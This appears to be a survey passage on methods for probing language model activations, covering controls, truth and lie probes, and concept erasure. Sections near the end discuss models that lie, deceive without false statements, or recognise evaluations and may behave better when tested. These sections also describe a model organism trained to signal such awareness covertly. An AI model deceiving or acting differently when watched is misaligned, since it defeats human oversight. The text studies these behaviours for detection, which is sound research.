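Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that probes may be useful for measuring ease of extraction and urge researchers to define it more rigorously. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) offers such a definition. It replaces total information with the information that a chosen family of predictors, such as all linear classifiers, can use. Computation can create this kind of information. In the four-point example from the previous section, a linear probe can get no information about the property from the two coordinates, but it can get one bit from their product if a layer computes it.

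*Conditional probing* (2021) applies this idea to comparisons with a baseline. One probe receives both the baseline representation and the activations, and another receives only the baseline. The difference in their performance measures how much the activations add for that type of probe.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the limit on information into a practical reference point. The floor is the best score available from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the best score available from all of it. A probe's score then becomes

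(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies whose true effects differed by an unknown amount. When the test data changed, the R² of a probe for one quantity in the calculation fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that the probe recovered went from 78% to 82%. The probe's R² fell because the new data contained less information, not because the model's representation had got worse. Garg also revisited four well-known claims about language models, including that they represent geography and truth. Some held up against a floor computed from the text alone, but the text largely accounted for others. In practice the floor and ceiling are often estimates, and too low a ceiling makes a model look better than it is.

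### Description length

A probe that needs a million examples to reach 97% has found a weaker regularity than one that needs a thousand. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by treating the labels as a message. A sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any compression. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. For S blocks, the total is

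L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ₊₁), summed over i from 1 to S − 1.

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of classes, and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. xᵢ₊₁ and yᵢ₊₁ are the activations and labels of the next block.

This invented example compares two models, A and B, on 100 labels from two classes. The table shows the probability that the current probe assigns to each correct label and the resulting code length of each block.

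| Labels | A: probability | A: bits | B: probability | B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.5 | 10.00 | 0.5 | 10.00 |
| 11–20 | 0.8 | 3.22 | 0.5 | 10.00 |
| 21–40 | 0.9 | 3.04 | 0.6 | 14.74 |
| 41–100 | 0.95 | 4.44 | 0.8 | 19.32 |
| Total | | 20.70 | | 54.06 |

The two probes might be equally accurate on new texts after training on all 100 labels, but the code for B is still more than twice as long because its probe needed more examples to learn the pattern.

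Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On the word embeddings, it reached 93.7% accuracy on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so its selectivity was negative. But the description length was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. For eight of ten probe designs, accuracy on this layer was higher for the random tags or did not properly separate them from the real ones, while description length distinguished them correctly for all ten. A second way of computing description length, which also counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave similar results.

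Description length and selectivity rank the two ELMo layers in opposite orders, so description length does not settle which layer is better. The real tags took 96 kilobits to encode from the first layer and 115 from the second, which favours the first layer, while selectivity favours the second. Code length reflects how easily a probe can predict the tags using any information in the layer, including word identity, whereas selectivity penalises a layer for making word identity easy to read.

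### Untrained networks

Comparisons between a model and an untrained copy depend heavily on which weights the researcher randomises. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and randomised the layers above them. On a larger tagging dataset, probes reached 91.3% from the embeddings alone, 95.7% from the first random layer and 97.8% from the first trained layer. Even random layers mix in information about neighbouring words, which evidently helps the probe. The gap between the two layers was larger when measured by description length, which was 192 kilobits for the trained layer and 294 for the random one.

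Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, reset all the parameters of the smallest GPT-2, including its embeddings, to random values. The accuracy of a probe with hidden layers fell from 94.0% to 47.9%, and that of a linear probe from 89.6% to 38.8%. Both probes still did much better than always guessing the most common tag, which gives 12.6%, presumably because the random activations still distinguish one word from another.

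Li and colleagues also found a problem with control tasks. If success on random tags depended only on the probe, resetting GPT-2 should not have affected it, but the accuracy of the probe with hidden layers fell from 69.6% to 45.7%. They also tested a method without a separate classifier. It trains a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the text, so that GPT-2 outputs the tag itself. This method reached only 13.1% on the reset model, which suggests that it learned very little by itself. It therefore ranked best of the three methods on the reset-model test, but worst on the control task, with a selectivity of 19.8.

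*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. Similarly, the paper reports that a simple probe on a BERT model with random weights predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews with nontrivial accuracy. It recommends testing results against randomised networks, because an effect can be large compared with chance but no larger than in a network that has learned nothing. For probes, this test removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects considerably smaller.

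### Shuffled labels

A permutation test shuffles the labels among the training examples, retrains the probe and records its score on held-out examples. Repeating this many times gives a null distribution, the range of scores to expect when there is nothing to find. The test is narrower than a control task, in which every occurrence of a word has the same label, so a probe that memorises words can still score well on new sentences. After a full shuffle there is no rule to learn, and even a powerful probe should score at chance. The test can therefore reveal only noise or a mistake in the procedure. The terminology can hide this difference. *Inside the Loop* (2026), a study of transformers that reuse their layers, defines "selectivity" as accuracy on real labels minus accuracy on shuffled ones.

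The number of shuffles limits how strong the evidence can be. The smallest possible p-value with m shuffles is 1/(m + 1). *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used 20 shuffles, so its minimum was about 0.048. Some researchers also require a minimum effect. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), a probe counts as successful only if its scores are significantly above those of shuffled probes and its mean accuracy is at least 5% higher.

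Choosing the best layer raises a probe's score even when the labels are shuffled. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes predicted whether models would answer medical questions correctly. With shuffled labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers but reached 0.622 at the best layer in one case. The real probes scored between 0.710 and 0.770, which is still higher than 0.622, but by a smaller margin than the 0.488 average suggests.

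*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether language models can report that someone has altered their activations. The models' answers were no better than chance. To check that the activations contained the information, Ferrara trained linear probes on 144 examples and tested them on 48. The probes were 95.8% accurate for one model and 75.0% for another, where chance was 50%.

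Ferrara had planned to accept the probes only if no shuffled probe was more than 10 points from chance. The largest differences in the two models were 12.5 and 10.4 points with 5 shuffles, and 22.9 and 20.8 points with 200, so the probes failed both times. The criterion was flawed, because the largest of many random results tends to grow with the number of draws. Ferrara concluded that the real probes should be compared with a percentile of the null distribution instead. The 95th percentile was 12.5 points, and none of the 200 shuffled probes matched the real ones, so p was below 0.005. The null distribution is as wide as one would expect from such a small test set, since guessing on 48 examples has a standard deviation of about 7 points.

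### Controls for position

A probe can also memorise things other than words. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, recorded activations while two models reasoned step by step on 25 tasks. They copied each activation into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the activation by whether that answer was correct. Linear probes predicted this label with an average AUROC of 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

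Earlier work had found that activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might only be estimating an activation's position in the text. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore adapted the control task in two ways. The first version gives all activations at the same position the same random label, which tests how well a probe can recognise positions. For Llama, the probe's AUROC on this version was 0.615. The second version shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels. The probe's AUROC on this version was 0.552, which gives a selectivity of 0.284.

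For all 50 combinations of model and task, the real probe did better than the version with labels shuffled within positions, so position accounts for little of the average result. The margin was sometimes small. For Qwen on causal judgement questions, it was 0.042, and the real probe's AUROC was only 0.524. Neither control tests whether the probe relies on the token at each position. Activations at tokens that state an intermediate result might succeed more often, and a probe could learn to recognise those tokens. Giving each token type one random label, as in Hewitt and Liang's original design, would show how easily a probe could do that.

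## Does a probe track the property it was trained to detect?

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) uses a familiar problem from image recognition to explain how probes for truth can go wrong. If every training photograph of a cow shows grass and every training photograph of a camel shows sand, a classifier can tell the animals apart from the ground alone. A classifier that does this will score perfectly on new photographs of the same kind but fail on a cow standing on a beach.

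Random-label controls do not detect this error, because the classifier in the example has found a real property that accompanies the label in this dataset rather than memorising anything. In text, that property may be the topic, the wording, the format, the position of a word or how likely the text is. To expose the error, researchers test the probe on data in which the label or the property occurs without the other.

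### Statements with "not"

Azaria and Mitchell trained probes with several hidden layers to predict whether a short statement such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" is true. The probes did fairly well on topics missing from their training data. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with Meta's LLaMA 30B, then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. The ranges below cover three late layers.

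| Topic of the test | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, more training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, the training data also included the original statements on the test topic and negated statements on the other topic. The probes still did only slightly better than chance, even though their training data contained the positive version of every test statement and hundreds of sentences with "not".

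A probe that had found nothing relevant would be right about half the time, so a score of 37% suggests that the probe detects something that accompanies truth in ordinary statements and falsehood in negated ones.

Marks and Tegmark suggest one candidate, which is how closely the things in a statement are associated, as Beijing is with China. As an invented example, suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is 3 if the two places are closely associated and −3 if they are not. A difference-of-means probe trained only on the first two statements below has the direction (2, 6), and one trained on all four has the direction (2, 0). Both probes have a threshold of 0.

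| Statement | Activation | Score with (2, 6) | Score with (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 3) | 20 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −3) | −20 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 3) | 16 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −3) | −16 | 2 |

The first probe classifies both ordinary statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. Across all four statements, association no longer predicts truth, so it cancels out of the difference of means.

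### Transfer between differently built datasets

Marks and Tegmark built their datasets to make such accompanying properties visible. In each dataset, the statements follow a fixed template that gives the country a city is in, the meaning of a Spanish word, or which of two numbers is larger. Other datasets negate these statements, replace "larger" with "smaller", or join two city statements with "and" or "or". They also tested their probes on three collections from earlier work that were more varied.

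They balanced the data. For the false city statements, they drew each wrong country as often as it appeared in the true ones. Otherwise, a statement ending in "China" might have been true more often than not. In the statements with "and", each half was true with probability 1/√2, independently of the other half, so the whole statement was true half the time.

In the Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on number comparisons, with both "larger" and "smaller", classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. The two datasets have different topics and templates, so this is much stronger evidence that the probes track truth than a high score on more number comparisons would be. Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer, as we would expect from the invented example. Transfer was also better in larger models. True and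 false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" in the 13-billion-parameter model, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

A truth probe might also be tracking how likely a statement is, because language models are trained to predict text. For the city statements, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gave each statement. For the negated city statements the correlation was −0.63, because the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". The correlation was 0.95 for statements about Spanish translations and −0.89 for their negations.

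Marks and Tegmark therefore trained probes on text that was neither true nor false. Each passage ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes were accurate on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on some of the datasets where likely statements tend to be false. A truth probe that succeeds on both kinds of dataset can't be detecting likelihood alone.

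### A two-dimensional subspace for truth

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failures on negated statements with two directions. One separates true from false statements in general, and the other reverses when the statement is negated. In simplified form,

activation = τ · g + τ · p · s + everything else,

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is the general truth direction and s is the polarity-sensitive one. True and false affirmative statements then separate along g + s, and negated ones along g − s. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of g and s, while training on both kinds makes it possible to isolate g.

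If g and s are perpendicular and s is k times as long as g, the cosine of the angle between the two separating directions is (1 − k²)/(1 + k²). For k = 3 the cosine is −0.8, so the directions are nearly opposite. For k = 1 they are perpendicular, and for k = 1/3 the cosine is 0.8. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar progression in the 13-billion-parameter model, where the directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and aligned in later layers.

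On simple statements, the new classifier was 94% accurate, according to a summary of *Truth is Universal*. A harder test used 52 realistic scenarios in which Llama 3 8B itself produced lies. These differed substantially from the training data, which contained only short statements on a few topics. The summary reports 79% accuracy for logistic regression and 95% for the new method, which conference slides by Bürger and colleagues put at 93.8%. However, *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that ended on a lie but poorly to longer formats.

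### True, or commonly believed?

None of these tests can distinguish truth from common belief, because the statements were chosen to be uncontroversial. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge this limitation. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the problem is hard to avoid in supervised training. Researchers need statements they can label with confidence, and such statements also tend to be widely believed, easy to verify and acceptable to assert. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would do as well on them as a probe for truth, and might do better, because the labels can contain common errors. One of the original datasets, for example, includes the statement that humans have five senses, which isn't clearly true.

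The general direction g could also be a combination of several features. The tests in *Truth is Universal* covered new topics, new types of statement and sentences that end in an exclamation mark. When asked, the paper's lead author said the tests cannot rule out a combination, since nobody can try every possible change of data.

Contrast-consistent search, a method from Burns and colleagues, avoids truth labels altogether. It takes pairs that consist of a statement and its negation, and trains a probe whose outputs p⁺ and p⁻ for the two should add up to 1 without both being 0.5. For each pair, the loss is

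(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

A probe that outputs 1 for every statement without "not" and 0 for every statement with "not" has a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues rescaled the activations to prevent this solution, but Levinstein and Herrmann still found it. At the last layer of LLaMA 30B, the average output was 0.968 for positive statements and 0.035 for negated ones, and the accuracy was 55%. The method worked much better on the larger Llama 2 models that Marks and Tegmark studied, so it doesn't always fail this way. Still, consistency cannot single out truth, because the probabilities of "true and commonly believed" and of its opposite also add to 1.

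### Lies, role-play and deception

When a model lies, something in the prompt usually gives it a reason to, and a lie probe may detect that reason instead of the lie. In the training data of several earlier probes, the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) was enough to predict the label. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth, lying and deception on data where the system prompt was not enough to predict the label.

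Researchers gave three models 15 personas, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses. When asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, a model playing a conspiracy theorist answers that the government faked it, while the same model as a plain assistant answers that the landing was real. Many of the probes failed when the researchers put both answers after the same conspiracy-theorist prompt, so that the prompt no longer revealed which one was false.

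To find out what the probes were reading instead, von Klinski and colleagues built three datasets in which truth runs against a property that might accompany it:

- Likelihood: the prompt includes questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards false answers. This makes a false answer to the next question more likely than a true one.
- The persona's belief: the system prompt describes someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not admit it.
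- Compliance: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. All eight were linear and differed mainly in their training data. A new probe, trained on elementary facts together with answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three tests. However, its designers already knew which weaknesses to fix, so its success is weaker evidence than the old probes' failures.

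The results also depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it responds as a plain assistant. A probe that follows a persona's beliefs fails by this standard, although it may correctly detect what is true from the persona's point of view. They chose this definition because a falsehood can harm users whatever caused it.

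Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, showed that some models can reliably deceive without saying anything false. A perfect truth probe would classify each statement they made correctly and still miss the deception. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published probes for deceptive behaviour in general. According to von Klinski and colleagues, Kretschmar and colleagues showed in a 2026 evaluation that these probes can also fail to generalise.

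Most tests of lie detectors use models that lie because of a prompt. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) compared such models with 13 that had been trained to lie, using four detectors, two of them activation probes. On prompted lies from 31 models, all four detectors did better on more capable models. Both probes did much worse on the models trained to lie. A detector that reads the model's written reasoning was still 82% accurate, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify what the models believed. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about a model's beliefs.

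### Does the model recognise a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It matters because a model may behave better in a test than in normal use. Labelling prompts to train a probe for it is difficult, because the model may not recognise a benchmark prompt as a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, and not to mention the evaluation in its reasoning (*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, 2026).

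They built ten linear probes on the original model, which had never learned the sign, and used them to predict where the trained model would produce it. The table shows the AUROC of two of these probes just before the model starts to reason. One was built from reasoning in which the original model mentioned a test. The other, TH-16, was built from the difference between prompts such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user".

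| Prompts | Probe from reasoning | TH-16 |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users' requests) | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 |

The probe from reasoning was the best of the ten, but it was still close to chance on two of the four sets. Donnelly and colleagues picked it by its results on these same sets, so its score of 0.661 is probably somewhat too high. TH-16 has the highest score in the table but is no better than chance on the other sets. All the BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. A probe can therefore do very well on BBH just by telling these two words apart.

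The sign is an imperfect label because it mostly tracks cues that a prompt is a test question, such as a multiple-choice format, rather than suspicions about why someone is asking. TH-16 might do better at detecting a different kind of evaluation awareness.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports more encouraging results with the same 16 pairs of prompts. In six models, the probe distinguished between prompts from WildChat and prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But this task is easier, because MASK and WildChat prompts also differ in topic, style and length, whereas Donnelly and colleagues compared prompts within each set. Heidari and colleagues argue that such differences are unlikely to explain the result, because the two prompts in each training pair have the same style and content. Matched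 pairs do make it less likely that the direction represents style, but the test prompts could still differ along it for reasons other than evaluation.

Their results for one model, Nemotron-49B, show how much the choice of token can matter. At the last token, the probe's AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance in the later ones. When they averaged the score over all tokens, the probe separated the two kinds of prompt in the middle layers but ranked them the wrong way round, with an AUROC of about 0.3. With a threshold set on two other benchmarks, its accuracy on MASK was below chance. Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC to about 0.7, but one would need labelled MASK prompts to know that.

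### How to choose contrast sets and held-out data

These results suggest the following procedure, with a truth probe as the example.

1. Define the property and list what might accompany it. For truth, the list would include the topic, negation, likelihood, common belief and instructions in the prompt. Try to predict the labels from each of these alone, and from simple features such as the first word and the length. If the first word gives an AUROC of 0.97, change the data before training a probe.

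2. Build contrast sets that break these links. Use equal numbers of true and false statements, both with and without "not", and let each ending occur equally often in true and false statements. If a lie probe is the goal, put honest and dishonest answers after the same prompt. Variety is worth more than size: *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), which used more than 40 training datasets, found that diversity improved transfer considerably, while the number of examples mattered less.

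3. Keep related examples on the same side of the split, as *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) did with its 6 to 12 transcripts per statement.

4. Hold out whole kinds of data as well. The same study also scored its lie probes on types of lie that were absent from training. For a truth probe, one might hold out a topic, a sentence structure and a conversation format. At least one held-out set should reverse each accompanying property on the list, for example with false statements that are more likely than true ones. Common belief calls for well-documented facts that most people get wrong, and the model has to know them.

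5. Choose the layer, token position, sign and threshold before looking at the held-out sets.

6. Report each set separately, because an average can hide a complete failure. Give the accuracy at the chosen threshold as well as the AUROC, since a threshold may not transfer even if the ranking does. If the probe is meant to raise an alarm, also report how many lies it catches at a fixed rate of false alarms. When one reply in a thousand is a lie, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about ten false alarms for every lie.

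7. If the probe fails on a held-out set, find out which accompanying property explains the failure and add suitable examples to the training data. That set is then no longer a fair test, so the improved probe needs a new one.

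## Does the model use what a probe can read?

A probe can read a property that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model's activation consists of two numbers, a and b, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model's output is 3a. A probe for the property z = b is always right, because it only has to read the second number. But setting b to 0 doesn't change the output for any input.

Deleting b gives the right answer here because a and b vary independently. Suppose instead that they agree in 90% of cases. When z = 1, the average of a is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and b is always 1, so the class mean is (0.8, 1). When z = −1, it is (−0.8, −1). The difference between the means is proportional to d = (0.8, 1). To project this direction out of an activation h, a researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

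h′ = h − (h · d / d · d) d.

For a = b = 1, h · d is 1.8 and d · d is 1.64, so h′ is about (0.12, −0.10) and the output falls from 3 to about 0.37. A researcher who saw this drop might conclude that the model uses z, although it never reads b. The projection also removed most of a, because a usually agrees with b. So both a successful probe and an experiment that removes what the probe found can wrongly suggest that a model uses that information.

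### Sentence encoders that did not need tense

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, created training tasks for which a particular property was useless. Their networks read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. From 392,702 training pairs, they selected the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences are in the past tense. Because tense never varies in these pairs, it can't help a network choose among the three answers. For comparison, they trained the same networks on a sample of the same size from the full data. They made similar datasets in which every subject, or every object, is singular.

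They then froze the networks and trained a probe with 200 hidden units to predict each property in other sentences. The probe's training and test sentences shared no target words, so it could not succeed by memorising them. The table shows the probe's accuracy on the average of a BiLSTM's vectors for all words in a sentence. A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads a sentence in both directions. Guessing would give 50%.

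| Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93 | 82.79 |
| Number of the subject | 79.53 | 78.81 |
| Number of the object | 76.11 | 75.48 |

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which another project had trained on a large collection of text. When the same type of network started from random embeddings and learned from the full data, the accuracy for tense fell from 82.48% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. Keeping tense constant again made little difference (63.07% against 63.75%).

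The rule used to select past-tense sentences agreed with the probing dataset's own tense labels only 89% of the time. An artificial task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b start with the same letter, and inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well and retained less information about the c, so spare capacity may partly explain why networks retain irrelevant information.

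### Amnesic probing

Researchers who study a finished model usually can't retrain it on different data. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) instead remove a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations and measure how the model's predictions change.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the part of speech from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the probe's nullspace, which removes every direction that the probe reads.
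3. Train a new probe on the result. It often succeeds too, because the information is spread over many directions. Repeat the projection until a new probe does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common class.
4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

The first three steps are an existing method of concept erasure called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP.

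Removing hundreds of directions could harm any model, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions. If this does as much damage, the experiment provides no evidence that the model uses the property. The second gives the correct labels back to the model as an extra input and retrains the part that predicts words. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage.

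The table shows the results for BERT's last layer. The model received the full text, including the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common class | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.00 | 11.44 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.50 | 13.22 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
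| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.34 | 31.76 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.53 | 86.09 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.12 | 59.25 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.09 | 58.51 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

A probe predicted with 85.12% accuracy whether a word starts a phrase, compared with 59.25% from always guessing the most common answer. But removing this information barely changed the model's word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.00% to 94.21%. So the last layer contained linearly readable information about phrase starts, but the final prediction step didn't depend on it.

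This conclusion doesn't extend to the whole model. Elazar and colleagues also ran BERT with the target word hidden, as it is during training. In this setup, removing the last layer's information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.89%, slightly more than random removal did. Removing this information from layers 5 and 7 had the largest effect.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, but six properties are too few to support a firm conclusion. The effects on individual words are more informative. When the target word was hidden, removing coarse part-of-speech information cut BERT's accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%, but its accuracy on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". Grammar largely determines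 where words like "the" and "of" go, so we would expect this pattern if BERT relied on grammatical information.

A model may also recompute a property that a researcher erases. When Elazar and colleagues erased the coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the target word visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. So if erasing a property from one layer doesn't change the output, later layers may have computed it again.

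The controls can detect general damage, but not the loss of a correlated feature that the model uses. In the two-number model with a = b = 1, removing a random direction leaves an average output of 1.5, so the drop to 0.37 looks specific to z. The projection leaves a multiple of a − 0.8b, so if the researcher supplies z = b again, a retrained output layer can recover 3a exactly. The model would therefore pass both controls, although it never uses b. Elazar and colleagues advise caution about causal interpretations, because the probes may rely on features that merely correlate with the labels.

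### A re-test with smaller edits

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment for three of the six properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). INLP needed 779 projections for grammatical relations and 765 for fine parts of speech. The space has only 768 dimensions, so very little of the original activations is left.

They compared INLP with two methods that remove about one direction per class. For each class, mean projection takes the difference between that class's mean activation and the mean of all the other classes, then projects out that direction. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), from Belrose and colleagues' *LEACE* (2023), makes the smallest edit that removes all linear information about the property. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting visible words, which was 94.12% before any edits. Each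 "random" column shows the effect of the same number of random projections.

| Property | INLP | Random | Mean projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.74 | 4.67 | 79.49 | 93.98 | 86.82 | 93.71 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.60 | 4.86 | 65.39 | 93.85 | 70.96 | 94.01 |
| Coarse part of speech | 72.95 | 90.21 | 86.87 | 94.05 | 90.18 | 93.95 |

For two of the three properties, random projections did more damage than INLP, so the INLP results don't show whether the model uses these properties. Mean projection and LEACE did more damage than random projections for all three. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the labels back, accuracy rose to about 97% with mean projection and LEACE, but with INLP it reached only 87% for grammatical relations.

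The re-test therefore supports the original conclusion that BERT's word prediction depends on these properties, but the effects are much smaller. Removing grammatical relations lowers its accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points, depending on the method, rather than by 87. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run, and they could not repeat the phrase experiments because the data was unavailable.

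### What LEACE guarantees

Belrose and colleagues prove that every class has the same mean activation if and only if no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the activation. The loss can be any convex function, including the one used in logistic regression.

One half of the proof uses the fact that a linear probe's average score over a class equals its score on the class mean. Because the loss is convex, replacing every activation with its class mean can't raise the average loss. If all the class means are equal, the probe gives every example the same score after this replacement, so on the original activations it can't do better than a constant guess.

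Many edits make the class means equal. The one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance, is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the mean activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated. P projects onto the directions that still vary with the labels, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech classes from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information decodable.

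In the two-number model with 90% agreement, LEACE turns (a, b) into (a − 0.8b, 0). Both class means are now (0, 0), as the theorem requires. But for a = b = 1 the output is 0.6 instead of 3, and this change wrongly suggests that the model uses z, even though LEACE makes the smallest complete edit. This is unavoidable, because a alone predicts z with 90% accuracy, so z is decodable as long as a remains intact.

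After LEACE, a non-linear probe could still recover z perfectly in this example, because the first number is 0.2 or −1.8 when z = 1, and −0.2 or 1.8 when z = −1. Even the rule "positive means z = 1" is right in 90% of cases. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because the rare errors lie so far on the wrong side that they raise the loss as much as the correct answers lower it. LEACE's guarantee covers the loss of linear probes, not the accuracy of every possible threshold. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide a property from all non-linear probes without damaging other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arises.

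In concept scrubbing, Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer to stop later layers from rebuilding an erased property. They fit the edits in order from the first layer because each edit changes the activations that later layers compute. In Meta's LLaMA 30B, scrubbing parts of speech raised the prediction loss from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.62. An older method that also equalises the class means, but with larger edits, raised the loss to 3.16. The model evidently relies heavily on parts of speech or something closely correlated with them, but the size of the effect again depends on the method.

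### Othello-GPT: editing a board inside a model

Removing the information is an imprecise test because almost any damage to a model lowers its accuracy. A more specific test is to change the information to a different value and check whether the output changes to match. Li, Hopkins and colleagues did this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) with Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on the board game Othello.

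Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs already on the board. Othello-GPT receives only a list of moves, such as E3 or D6, and predicts the next one. Its training includes no description of the board or the rules. The model has 8 layers, activations of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where players can place a disc.

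Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, they trained another model without any game that opens with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That model's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the 27% for linear probes on an untrained network. Non-linear probes were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with more than 25% on an untrained network.

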